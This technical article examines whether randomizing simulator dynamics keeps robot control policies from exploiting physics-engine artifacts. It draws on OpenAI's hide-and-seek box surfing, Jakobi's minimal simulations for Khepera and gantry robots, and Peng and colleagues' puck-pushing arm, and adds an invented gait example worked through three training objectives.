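# Does dynamics randomization stop robot policies from relying on simulator artifacts?

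## What simulator artifacts are and what randomization changes

A robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to the next command for its motors. Learning a policy by trial and error takes many trials. On a physical robot these are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often run them in a physics simulator and then copy the finished policy onto the hardware. The simulator contains errors, and many of them just make the real robot perform slightly worse than the simulated one. A few, however, let the simulated robot gain speed or grip by doing something no real robot could do. Training strengthens the behavior that produced the gain, and that behavior fails on hardware.

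A *simulator artifact* is a feature of simulated physics that real physics lacks, such as two objects passing partly through each other. An *exploit* is behavior that earns reward in simulation by using an artifact.

*Dynamics randomization* is a common remedy. Engineers train one policy across many versions of the simulator, drawing friction, mass, damping and delay at random, usually afresh for each episode (one attempt at the task). Jakobi applied an early version of the idea to evolved robot controllers in the 1990s. Engineers randomize because they don't know the real robot's friction exactly. They often also hope that an error that helps in one version of the simulator will be missing from the next, so no behavior can come to depend on it. Whether this works depends on which errors change when the randomized parameters change.

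### One step of a simulator

Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, divide a typical simulator into three routines. Rigid-body dynamics works out how the robot would accelerate if it touched nothing. Collision detection finds the bodies that touch or overlap, and for each pair it computes a distance (negative if they overlap), the points of contact and the direction in which the bodies should push apart. Contact dynamics then computes the forces at those points. Everything meets in one equation:

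$$M(q)\,\ddot q + b(q,\dot q) = u + J^\top f$$

Here $q$ lists the joint angles and positions, $M$ holds the masses and inertias, $b$ collects gravity and the forces that come from rotation, $u$ is what the motors apply, and $f$ is the contact forces, which $J^\top$ converts into their effect on the joints. The simulator solves for the acceleration $\ddot q$ and moves time forward by a small step $\Delta t$, often a few thousandths of a second:

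$$\dot q^{+} = \dot q + \ddot q\,\Delta t, \qquad q^{+} = q + \dot q^{+}\,\Delta t$$

Then it starts again from the new position.

The problems are mostly in $f$. Real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and microscopic bumps catching, which nobody can simulate at the scale of a robot. Physics engines instead reproduce the overall effect with two rules: solid bodies do not overlap, and friction resists sliding up to a limit proportional to how hard the surfaces press together. Enforcing both rules exactly is computationally hard, so many engines relax one of them. Beker and colleagues show that convex relaxations, which turn the contact problem into an easier optimization problem, can make a sliding object rise from the surface (lift-off) and an object that should stay put drift (creep).

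MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in reinforcement learning, uses such a relaxation. According to *Computation*, a chapter of its documentation, a contact can keep pushing while the bodies are separating, and an object can start to slip only by also moving a little away from the surface. The developers concede that these effects are undesirable but argue that they matter little in practice because real materials deform too. That defense is fair for a rubber foot but weaker for stiff parts. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) mentions two less benign consequences of the same relaxation. Objects can glide along at a distance from each other, and contacts can slip slowly as if through a thick liquid.

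Genesis World, a newer engine, handles contact the way MuJoCo does. Its solver never enforces a constraint exactly, and Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes this as a deliberate trade for stability at large time steps. The engine also approximates the round cone of possible friction forces with a four-sided pyramid, which makes friction depend slightly on the direction of sliding. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compared implementations of the main contact model variants and found that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

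One of these artifacts has a formula. In the family of contact models that relaxes the no-gap rule, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the distance at which contact acts at

$$\Delta t \cdot \mu \cdot \lVert c_T \rVert$$

which is the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a step of 2 milliseconds, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a sliding speed of 1 meter per second, the gap is 1 millimeter. A walking robot would hardly notice. For a peg that has to enter a tight hole, a millimeter may decide the outcome.

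### Why reward maximization finds artifacts

In reinforcement learning, the policy receives a reward at every step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the simulated return, without comparing the simulated motion with real motion. A well-timed push and a slight grip that only the simulator allows therefore count the same if they raise the return by the same amount. Training also runs through far more situations than any engineer will look at.

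*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) treats this as an established problem and gives it as a reason for randomizing. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a policy can learn to exploit overlapping bodies, spurious impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. The survey says that which of these the optimizer can find depends on the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and constraint softness, and it does not list friction or mass.

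*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a simulator that was itself a neural network, fitted to recordings of a walking robot. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. In rebuilt versions of the simulator, policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes outside the learned simulator. Their simulated states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than those of a reference policy, so training had led them to states and commands where the simulator had no data and its errors happened to be favorable. A hand-written physics engine models falls and will have different errors, but training puts the same pressure on policies to exploit them.

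### The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes

The best-known exploit of this kind comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), which trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves. They could also grab a nearby object or lock it in place, but they got no direct reward for touching objects.

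During training, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the far edge of the play area. The researchers expected the progression to end there. After 380 million episodes, the seekers began to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, grab the box from on top, and ride it to the fort. This works because the movement action applies a force to the agent whether or not the agent touches the ground, and the grabbed box moves with the agent. A real animal standing on a box could push only against the box, so it could not move the box this way.

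Box surfing results from the rule for how agents move, which the researchers wrote themselves, rather than from the physics engine. Baker and colleagues classify it as an exploit of small inaccuracies in the design of the environment. They report that agents also exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation, and OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in a post that agents quite often find unintended uses of an environment or its physics engine. The trade site Packt Hub relayed two examples that involve contact. Hiders removed ramps from the play area by abusing contact physics, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. All of these are exploits by the definition above, because they depend on features that real physics lacks.

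This environment varied the team size, the number of boxes (three to nine), their shape, the agents' starting positions and the layout of the walls from game to game. The list of randomized properties does not include friction, mass, damping or delay. Baker and colleagues also tested settings with less variation. All three settings with random walls reached all six stages of strategy, including surfing, even the one with single-agent teams and seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, the game reached either four stages or two, and with everything fixed it reached two.

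The exploit therefore appeared where layouts varied most. The researchers' explanation is that varied layouts help agents discover tool use in general, including surfing, so this does not mean that variation itself causes exploits. But randomizing the scene gave no protection, because the rule about forces was the same in every layout and agents could always rely on it. The hiders eventually countered surfing by locking all the boxes before they built their fort, but the artifact remained in the simulator.

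Randomizing friction and mass would probably not have prevented surfing, since an agent on a heavier box can still push itself through the air. It seems more likely to have prevented the ramp launch, which needed a particular angle and might have failed under different friction. These are guesses, because the experiments varied only teams, objects and layouts.

### Domain parameters and three training objectives

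A simulator's *domain parameters*, written together as $\xi$, are its adjustable numbers, such as friction, mass, damping and delay. Each value of $\xi$ gives one simulator, and the *randomized family* is the set of all simulators that the chosen ranges can produce. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a family of decision problems from which training samples one member per episode.

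Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, point out that drawing simulator parameters once per episode has no rigorous theoretical justification. It does have a practical one, because careless randomization can add artifacts. For example, if the cubes in a simulated stack change size at every time step while their positions stay fixed, they will lose contact or intersect, and the simulator will produce motion that has no physical cause.

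For a policy with parameters $\theta$ in the simulator $\xi$, the expected return is

$$J(\theta,\xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r_\xi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r_\xi$ the reward and $\gamma$ a factor, at most 1, that discounts later rewards. Training on a single simulator maximizes $J$ at one value of $\xi$. With a whole family there is a choice to make about how to combine the returns.

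The usual choice is the average over the distribution $p(\xi)$ from which training draws:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

Worst-case training looks only at the least favorable member of the family, with $\Xi$ standing for all the allowed parameter values:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ J(\theta,\xi)$$

Researchers often approximate this with an *adversary*, a second learned policy that picks disturbances or parameters to lower the first policy's reward. Muratore and colleagues warn that an unrestricted adversary can always create situations in which the first policy cannot win and so learns nothing.

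A compromise comes from *EPOpt* (2016). It averages over only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of draws:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\ \big|\ J(\theta,\xi)\le y_\epsilon(\theta)\big]$$

where $y_\epsilon(\theta)$ is the return that the policy falls short of in a fraction $\epsilon$ of draws. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ gives back the plain average, and shrinking $\epsilon$ toward zero approaches the worst case.

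### An invented example

In this made-up example, a walking robot can use either of two gaits. The first doesn't rely on simulator artifacts and has a return of 100 in every simulator in the family. The second exploits an artifact that lets the robot's feet sink into the floor and grip it. Its return is 130 in simulators where the artifact works and 40 where it fails. Let $p$ be the share of simulator draws in which the artifact works.

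Under the average objective, the exploit scores $130p + 40(1-p) = 40 + 90p$, which exceeds 100 when $p$ is above two thirds. Training therefore still favors the exploit when it fails in just under a third of the training simulators.

Under the worst-case objective, the exploit scores 40 if it fails in any draw, so the gait that doesn't rely on the artifact scores higher unless the artifact works in every draw.

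A policy can also be scored by its average over the worst tenth of draws. The exploit scores 130 when the artifact works and 40 when it fails. If the artifact works in 95% of draws, half of the worst tenth are failures, so the exploit averages 85 and loses. If it works in 98%, only a fifth are failures, so the exploit averages 112 and wins.

The three results are one result. As long as the failing draws make up no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the total, the exploit scores $130 - 90(1-p)/\epsilon$ on the worst $\epsilon$, and this is above 100 exactly when

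$$p > 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{3}$$

The threshold is two thirds when $\epsilon = 1$, about 96.7% when $\epsilon = 0.1$, and approaches 100% as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. A more pessimistic objective therefore raises the threshold, but it includes no check of whether a behavior is physically possible.

So far the robot has had to commit to one gait, but many policies have memory. Peng and colleagues deliberately use a network that summarizes past states and actions, so the policy can infer which dynamics it is in and act accordingly. With such a memory, the invented robot could give up 5 points of return to test the floor, then use the exploit where the artifact works and the honest gait where it fails. Its return would be 125 in the first case and 95 in the second, for an average of $95 + 30p$, which exceeds 100 when the artifact works in more than one sixth of draws. The memory that makes these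 policies adaptable therefore also lowers the share of draws above which the exploit is worth using, from two thirds to one sixth.

| Share of draws where the artifact works | Average: exploit | Average: test, then switch | Worst tenth: exploit | Worst tenth: test, then switch | Worst case: exploit | Worst case: test, then switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85 | 110 | 40 | 95 | 40 | 95 |
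| 80% | 112 | 119 | 40 | 95 | 40 | 95 |
| 95% | 125.5 | 123.5 | 85 | 110 | 40 | 95 |
| 98% | 128.2 | 124.4 | 112 | 119 | 40 | 95 |
| 100% | 130 | 125 | 130 | 125 | 130 | 125 |

The honest gait scores 100 in every cell. At 95%, under the worst-tenth objective, the plain exploit scores 85 and loses to the honest gait, but the switching version scores 110 and beats it. At 100%, the exploit beats the honest gait under all three objectives, and there is no longer any reason to test the floor first.

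The example understates how much randomization would hurt the honest gait. Ranges wide enough to break an artifact also make the task harder, and *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control* notes both this difficulty and the potential for a more cautious policy. If wider ranges reduced the honest gait's return to 80 and left the exploit's two returns unchanged, the plain exploit would need to work in only four ninths of draws to win on average.

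### Artifacts that vary and artifacts that every draw shares

The outcome in the example depends on $p$, which depends on which domain parameters the engineer randomizes and how widely. If an artifact appears only for some values of those parameters, $p$ is below 1 and randomization can help. A *shared artifact*, such as the one behind box surfing, is present in every member of the randomized family. Every draw may then reward the same exploit, so adding draws makes no difference.

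The contact gap from earlier falls in between. Its formula contains friction, so randomizing friction changes its size. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, a sliding speed of 1 meter per second, and a friction coefficient drawn uniformly between 0.25 and 1, the gap ranges from 0.5 to 2 millimeters. An exploit that needs a gap of at least 1.5 millimeters works in a third of draws, which is too few for the plain version to survive under the average objective in the invented example. One that needs only 0.4 millimeters works in every draw. Randomization can therefore remove exploits that need a large gap, even though the artifact is present in every draw.

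Shrinking the time step would also shrink the gap. An artifact can therefore be shared across the randomized simulations simply because nobody varied the setting that controls it. A *structural error* is a difference from reality that no setting of the domain parameters removes. *Physical AI* gives the examples of a model that omits the twisting of a cable and one that omits the deformation of a soft gripper pad. Structural errors often only make the policy worse, but the dangerous ones here are those that raise the simulated return.

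### Four grades of evidence

Most studies of randomization report that the policy worked, but that claim can rest on any of four grades of evidence: tests with new parameters in the same physics engine, tests in another engine, trials on hardware, or direct measurement of the policy's use of simulator artifacts.

Testing a policy at new parameters takes little compute and will catch overfitting to the particular draws it trained on, which the *simulation optimization bias* measures. It can't detect reliance on shared artifacts, because the new simulators contain them too. In the invented example with $p = 1$, the exploit would pass this test with a perfect score of 130.

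Another engine has a different solver and often different contact rules, so a *sim-to-sim test* across engines can expose an artifact that no parameter setting affects. But the engines have to differ enough. MuJoCo and Genesis World both use soft constraints, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* groups the widely used engines Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART into one family with the same linear treatment of friction. A policy could pass in all four while relying on an error they share.

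Hardware has no simulator artifacts, so a trial on the real robot is the test that matters for anyone who wants a working robot, but it is less informative about why the robot works. A failure might come from an artifact, a camera, an unfamiliar object or a badly chosen success criterion. Success is ambiguous too. On a real floor, where the invented robot's feet do not sink in, the plain exploit returns only 40, so the failure is easy to notice. The switching policy tests the floor first. If the floor resembles the training draws in which the artifact failed, the policy walks without the exploit and returns 95, compared with 100 for a policy that never uses the exploit. Few hardware studies run enough trials to detect that difference, and the switching policy would still use the exploit on any floor that passed its test. *Physical AI* notes that even before *zero-shot transfer*, which means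 running the policy on the real robot with no further training, engineers may have used real data to fit the simulator's parameters or to choose among versions of the policy.

A researcher can test for reliance on an artifact directly by logging how deeply bodies overlap while the policy collects its reward, or by switching the artifact off and checking whether the return drops. As a simpler check, *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful simulated runs with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or perturbed contact parameters, and discarding any behavior that stops succeeding. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes moved during the game, and the onset of surfing increased that distance only slightly, so an exploit that is obvious on video can easily go unnoticed in a general statistic. Common tools do not make more specific measurements easy. *Learning Dexterous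 Manipulation* observes that the paper introducing Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's simulator for training on graphics processors, never uses the word "penetration", and that the contact sensor in the related Isaac Lab reports force, duration and an average contact point but does not measure contact quality.

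## Evolved controllers and Jakobi's minimal simulations

Roboticists ran into simulator exploits well before reinforcement learning became common in their field. In the early 1990s, researchers in *evolutionary robotics* began to design robot controllers (their word for policies) by artificial selection. A computer generates a population of controllers, usually small neural networks, and scores each one on a task. This score, called *fitness*, plays the role of the return. The computer then mixes and randomly alters the parameters of high scorers to make offspring, which replace low scorers. If the scoring happens in simulation, selection favors exploits for the same reason that reinforcement learning does.

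Scoring controllers on real robots avoids the problem but takes a long time. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot needed 65 hours to evolve simple navigation without collisions. Simulation was faster, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi's group at the University of Sussex had suggested adding more noise to the simulator than the real robot has, in the hope of blurring the simulator's errors.

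### Too little noise and too much

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested the suggestion on the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 centimeters across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and measure light. The researchers fitted the constants of their two-dimensional simulator to measurements from the real robot. They evolved controllers for two tasks: driving around a small arena without hitting obstacles, and driving toward a lamp.

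The researchers compared three noise levels. With zero noise, the simulated robot always reacted identically in the same situation. With observed noise, its random errors had the spread the researchers had measured on the real robot, and double noise doubled that spread. They ran evolution five times for each task and noise level, for 30 runs in total. They gave each evolved controller two marks out of ten, one for the quality of its behavior in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behavior matched it.

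| Task | Noise in simulation | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | Zero | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Observed | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | Zero | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | Observed | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Controllers evolved with observed noise did best on both marks in both tasks, but this is weak evidence because each average covers only five runs and the researchers marked their own controllers. Two individual failures are more informative because the researchers worked out what caused them.

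One controller from the zero-noise runs avoided obstacles by always turning exactly ninety degrees. This relied on a simulator artifact, perfect repeatability, which let it go around the arena forever and score well. The real robot never responds in quite the same way twice, so its turns were never exactly ninety degrees and it could not settle into the circuit. Its network was also blind on one side, and it ended up hitting objects.

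The other failure came from the double-noise runs. This controller sought the lamp with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were barely lit, and their readings were too low to drive the wheels. In simulation, noise occasionally raised both readings at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors had too little noise for this to happen. The robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The match between its simulated and real behavior scored 2 out of 10, the lowest mark in the study.

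So the excess noise, which was supposed to hide artifacts, had become a shared artifact itself. The individual errors were random, but their spread was the same in every trial, and a controller could rely on it. Jakobi and colleagues still saw some inconclusive support for the blurring idea, since most controllers coped with differences between individual sensors that they had not modeled.

### Base set and implementation aspects

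Two years later, Jakobi concluded that the randomness has to change between trials as well as within them, and built a theory around this, the *radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis*, which divides the contents of a simulator in two. The *base set* consists of the real interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the designer wants the behavior to depend on, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. Anything else that a controller could come to depend on is an *implementation aspect*, which has no basis in reality but must be given some value for the program to run.

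Implementation aspects can be hard to notice. Suppose a designer knows only that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulator still has to pick a value, so it might always return 7 or draw uniformly from the whole interval. The range belongs to the base set, but the way the simulator picks a value within it is an implementation aspect. A controller that relies on the value always being 7 will probably fail on the real robot.

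Jakobi argued that two conditions together are enough for a controller to work in reality. It must depend on the modeled base set and nothing else (*base set exclusive*), and it must tolerate the errors in that model (*base set robust*). The method for producing such controllers has three steps:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and build a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so much that no controller can score well consistently while relying on one.
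3. Vary the modeled base set from trial to trial by a smaller amount, enough to cover its likely difference from reality but not so much that successful controllers fail to evolve.

A fitness score averages several trials, so under step 2 each controller is tested on several versions of every implementation aspect. Jakobi wrote that for this to work, the versions must have nothing in common. This is equivalent to requiring that they share no artifacts. He conceded that this might be very difficult in practice and made a weaker claim instead, that if an aspect is unreliable enough, it is much easier for controllers to evolve to ignore it than to use it reliably.

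The hypothesis surprisingly implies that a crude simulator should produce controllers that transfer just as well as those from an accurate one, provided that the variation is right. But a crude simulator may need so much variation that no reliable controller evolves. Critics had argued that simulators for complex robots would become too slow and too laborious to be worth building. Jakobi responded with *minimal simulations*, which model the base set simply and make everything else unreliable.

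Modern randomization of friction and mass corresponds mostly to step 3. Step 2 would also require varying things like the contact rules, and training one policy in several physics engines comes closer to doing this.

### A maze and a triangle

Jakobi tried the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drives down a corridor and passes a lamp on its left or right. At the junction, it must remember which side the lamp was on and turn that way.

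The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two lookup tables, and it modeled the T-shaped maze as two separate straight corridors. The simulated robot drove down the first corridor until the program turned it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimeters, so their readings there are nearly the same as at a real junction. They differ behind the robot, where the simulator has a continuous wall and the real maze has the opening the robot came through.

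Jakobi treated the readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. In some trials they were at their maximum, in others low, and in others completely random. He also varied the width of the corridors (13 to 23 centimeters), the length of the first corridor (40 to 60 centimeters), the length of its lit section and the robot's starting angle from trial to trial. The base set varied less. In each trial, the simulation added a small constant error to the wheel speeds, so that the robot curved when it should have gone straight, and drew new constants for the infrared sensors. Jakobi left momentum out of every trial because he judged it unnecessary for such a light robot.

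After about 1,000 generations, which took four hours, Jakobi copied an evolved network onto the real robot and ran 60 trials in a row, 20 at each of three corridor widths. All 60 succeeded. One corridor was 11 centimeters wide, narrower than any in training, so a third of the trials tested the controller outside its randomized range.

The other experiment used Sussex's gantry robot, a camera that hangs from a frame and moves around a black arena as if it were on wheels. It had to approach a white triangle on the wall and ignore a white square. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for this task on the gantry itself that were about 80% reliable as long as the lighting stayed within certain limits. Those controllers failed completely under the laboratory's "disco lights", a set of lamps flashing at different frequencies, which Jakobi used as the test.

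The simulator used very little information about light. A pixel pointed at a bare wall returned a value from 0 to 13, one pointed at either shape returned 14 or 15, and one pointed at the floor or ceiling could return anything from 0 to 15. The method for choosing values within these ranges was an implementation aspect. In each trial, the values changed randomly over time, changed when the robot turned, or stayed constant. A controller could therefore learn that shapes are brighter than walls, but not any particular pattern of light.

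For the base set, Jakobi changed the camera's angle, the momentum and the wheel speeds between trials and moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 centimeters. Jakobi based these ranges on known faults of the machine, which had a warped mirror, loose drive belts and rollers that slid instead of rolling. The variation made evolution harder. Repeated runs with the type of network from the earlier gantry experiments failed to produce a reliable controller, so Jakobi had to switch to another type.

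An evolved network then ran 200 trials on the real gantry under full disco lighting and succeeded in 195. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking the light. In another, the robot drove into a wall for no known reason. In the other three, it started from the position furthest from the triangle, missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

Both results come from trials on hardware, and Jakobi deliberately counted only whether the robot did the task, not whether it moved as it had in simulation. Neither experiment included a control with the implementation aspects held constant, so the success rates do not show how much varying them contributed. Controllers could transfer without Jakobi's method. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (1998), surveying the field in *Evolutionary Robotics*, describe a network that Yamauchi and Beer evolved in simulation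 in 1994, which identified landmarks correctly in 17 of 20 trials on a real robot.

The gantry result is still the better evidence about artifacts. The disco lights changed how pixel values arise within their intervals, which is exactly what Jakobi had made unreliable, and the controller kept working. This comes close to directly testing whether the controller relied on one particular implementation aspect. The earlier controllers had evolved on real hardware and had still come to depend on an incidental feature of their surroundings.

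### A walker whose simulator hardly varied

*Running Across the Reality Gap* extended Jakobi's minimal simulation to an eight-legged robot about 30 centimeters long, with two motors in each leg. The robot had to walk forward, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers. A conventional simulator would have to calculate what happens when legs collide, when the belly drags on the ground, or when some legs push against others. Jakobi left these interactions out because they never occur when the robot walks well.

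The resulting model of walking is physically wrong. It calculates the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of its four legs, and it weights each movement by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the closer the leg is to the ground. In Jakobi's example, all four legs on one side move by 0.1. Two of them are pushing and have a weight of 0.8, while two are swinging back to their starting positions and have a weight of 0.2. The side's speed is

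$$2(0.1 \times 0.8) - 2(0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.12$$

A real leg in the air does not slow the robot down, but in this model the robot goes faster if it lifts its returning legs higher, and its speed rises to 0.16 when their weight is zero. Lifting the returning legs is also correct on a real floor, so the controller can be left to exploit this error fully, which leads to a proper walk. Penalties for losing balance and for dragging the belly discouraged behavior that the model could not represent.

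The program tested each controller in four situations, in random order: no obstacle, an obstacle on the left, an obstacle on the right, and a bump in front. Jakobi varied nothing else to help the controllers transfer. The model was close enough to reality for good walking, according to the paper, and the simulated sensors were so simple that they offered nothing else to rely on. *Closed-Loop Neuromorphic Benchmarks* (Stewart, DeWolf and colleagues, 2015) describes minimal simulations as unreliable in almost every respect and lists multi-legged walkers among the successes. That description fits the maze and gantry simulations but not the simulation of this walker.

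Reliable controllers evolved in about 3,500 generations, or 14 hours, and they made the real robot walk and avoid obstacles satisfactorily. Jakobi gives no measurements from the robot, which had no sensors to record the positions of its legs, and acknowledges that the reader has to accept this claim without data. Meyer and colleagues write that the controllers transferred perfectly, which is more than the published data support. According to a footnote in Jakobi's paper, an early bug made the program apply the penalty for losing balance more or less at random, but the controllers that evolved still worked on the robot. Either the penalty mattered less than Jakobi had thought, or the task left a lot of room for error.

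This experiment is therefore evidence for a defense other than randomization, in which the designer arranges the model and the fitness score so that the highest-scoring behavior is one the simulator gets roughly right. Jakobi warns that this may be useless for many robots and tasks, because the physics of successful behavior may not be obvious in advance or may not differ much from the physics of other behavior.

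### The problem of listing every implementation aspect

Step 2 of the method applies to every implementation aspect, so the designer needs a complete list. Jakobi says identifying these aspects is the hardest part of making them unreliable, and notes that most are side effects of the modeling and can be hard to spot. A designer can make this list for 300 lines of their own code. A general physics engine is much larger, other people wrote it, and its artifacts come from choices such as the time step, the friction approximation and the softness of contacts. Few users could list them all. Many of these artifacts are also rules, so they have no range of values to sample.

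If Jakobi's method had been applied to the hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes, the designers would have asked which of the agents' interactions had a counterpart in reality. Propelling oneself from the top of a box, unlike pushing off from the ground, has none. The designers could then have made surfing unreliable by randomizing the effect of the movement command whenever an agent stood on a box. But someone would have had to think of an agent standing on a box while holding it, and the researchers did not expect surfing until they saw it.

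Contact poses a further difficulty, which no list can solve. Jakobi's wheeled robots succeeded by not touching the walls, so it did not matter what the simulator did in a collision. A robot cannot push a peg into a hole without contact, so contact belongs in the base set, which gets only the smaller variation of step 3. The designer therefore cannot make contact unreliable, even though it is the part of the simulator with the worst errors. Varying friction and stiffness will cover an error in their values, but not a structural error in the contact rule.

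Jakobi's scoring also made the method look safer than it would be for many modern tasks. Fitness was an average over trials, and on the gantry the score was 100 minus the final distance to the triangle. No exploit could score higher than a controller that simply reached the triangle, so an exploit that failed in even a few trials would have a lower average than a controller that always succeeded. A reward for walking speed has no such ceiling. In the invented walking example, an unreliable exploit could have the higher average because it earned more than the ordinary gait when it worked.

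Jakobi's fallback claim, that ignoring an unreliable aspect is easier to evolve than using it, probably also depends on the size of the network. The maze controllers had about ten neurons, and remembering the lamp was already hard for them. A large policy with memory has more capacity to test the simulator and then switch behavior, as the invented robot did. The 1997 experiments cannot show how far the claim holds for such policies.

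### Choosing controllers that transfer

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) took a different approach, which needs no list of artifacts. Because solutions found in simulation often work badly on the real device, they propose in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that the optimization algorithm should account for the simulator's limits. The algorithm uses a *transferability function*, which takes a description of a candidate solution and returns a score for how well the simulator can be trusted on it.

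In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos, Mouret and Doncieux argue that fitness in simulation and transfer to reality often conflict, because the most successful simulated solutions tend to rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly. Their algorithm therefore has two objectives, high simulated fitness and a small difference between simulated and real behavior. Measuring that difference for every candidate would take too many trials on the robot, so the algorithm measures it for a few candidates during the search and fits a model that predicts it for the others.

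Suppose the simulator in the invented walking example always contains the artifact. The gait that exploits it scores 130 in simulation and 40 on the real floor, a difference of 90, while the other gait scores 100 in both. One real trial of each would distinguish them, even if nobody knew that the simulated feet had been sinking into the floor. With thousands of candidates and only a few real trials, the method depends on similar controllers having similar gaps between simulation and reality. A rare exploit could still go undetected if the description given to the model makes it look like a gait that doesn't use the artifact.

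Koos and colleagues tested the approach on a navigation task with an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and on a walking task with a four-legged robot that had eight motorized joints. On both tasks, it found controllers that performed well and transferred, using only about ten experiments on the physical robot. One of the methods they compared it with added noise to the simulation and was inspired by Jakobi's work, but it may not have followed his method fully. Jakobi's theory requires a base set chosen for the task, large variation between trials in everything outside it, and smaller variation within it. A noise method that lacks any of these can fail without refuting the theory, as the double-noise Khepera did in 1995.

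## Pushing a puck and turning a cube: OpenAI's randomized training

Twenty years after Jakobi's experiments, researchers at OpenAI randomized the dynamics in the physics engine MuJoCo and trained much larger policies with memory. Advocates of dynamics randomization often cite two of the OpenAI experiments, in which a robot arm pushes a puck and a robot hand turns a cube.

### A puck on a table

Peng and colleagues trained a policy for a seven-jointed arm from the company Fetch Robotics. In each episode the arm had to push a puck to a random spot on a table. The reward was 0 at every step when the puck was within 7 centimeters of the target, slightly more than the puck's own radius, and −1 at every other step. The randomization covered 95 parameters, including these:

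| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of each part of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Strength of the joint controller's response | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Damping of the puck | 0.01 to 0.2 newton-seconds per meter |
| Height of the table | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
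| Average extra time between commands | 1 to 8 ms, on top of 40 ms |

Most values stayed the same for a whole episode, but the extra time and some added sensor noise changed at every step. The researchers did little calibration. When they sent the same commands to the real arm and the simulated one, the joints followed clearly different paths.

The physics engine, its contact rules and its time step of 2 milliseconds stayed fixed. If the contact-gap formula from earlier applies, a puck sliding at 0.1 meters per second would have had a gap between 0.02 and 1 millimeter, depending on friction. The tolerance was 70 millimeters, so a policy could hardly gain anything from such a gap. The return also could not exceed zero, so an exploit could help only by getting the puck to the target sooner or more reliably. Pushing a puck is therefore a weak test of whether randomization removes exploits.

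The main policy was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of *recurrent* network. A recurrent network's memory is a set of numbers that it carries from one step to the next and updates with each new observation. The policy never received the friction or the masses, but a second network, needed only in training to estimate future reward, did.

| Policy | Randomized training | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm |
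|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM memory | Yes | 91% | 89% (25 of 28) |
| Sees the last eight states and actions | Yes | 87% | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Sees only the current state | Yes | 83% | 67% (8 of 12) |
| Sees only the current state | No | 51% | 0% (0 of 10) |

The two policies without memory give the fairest comparison because they differ only in randomization. The policy trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, and the one trained without it succeeded in none of 10. The results don't include an LSTM policy trained without randomization. The LSTM's advantage over the other randomized policies on the real arm is only about one and a half standard errors, so the evidence for memory is weaker than the evidence for randomization.

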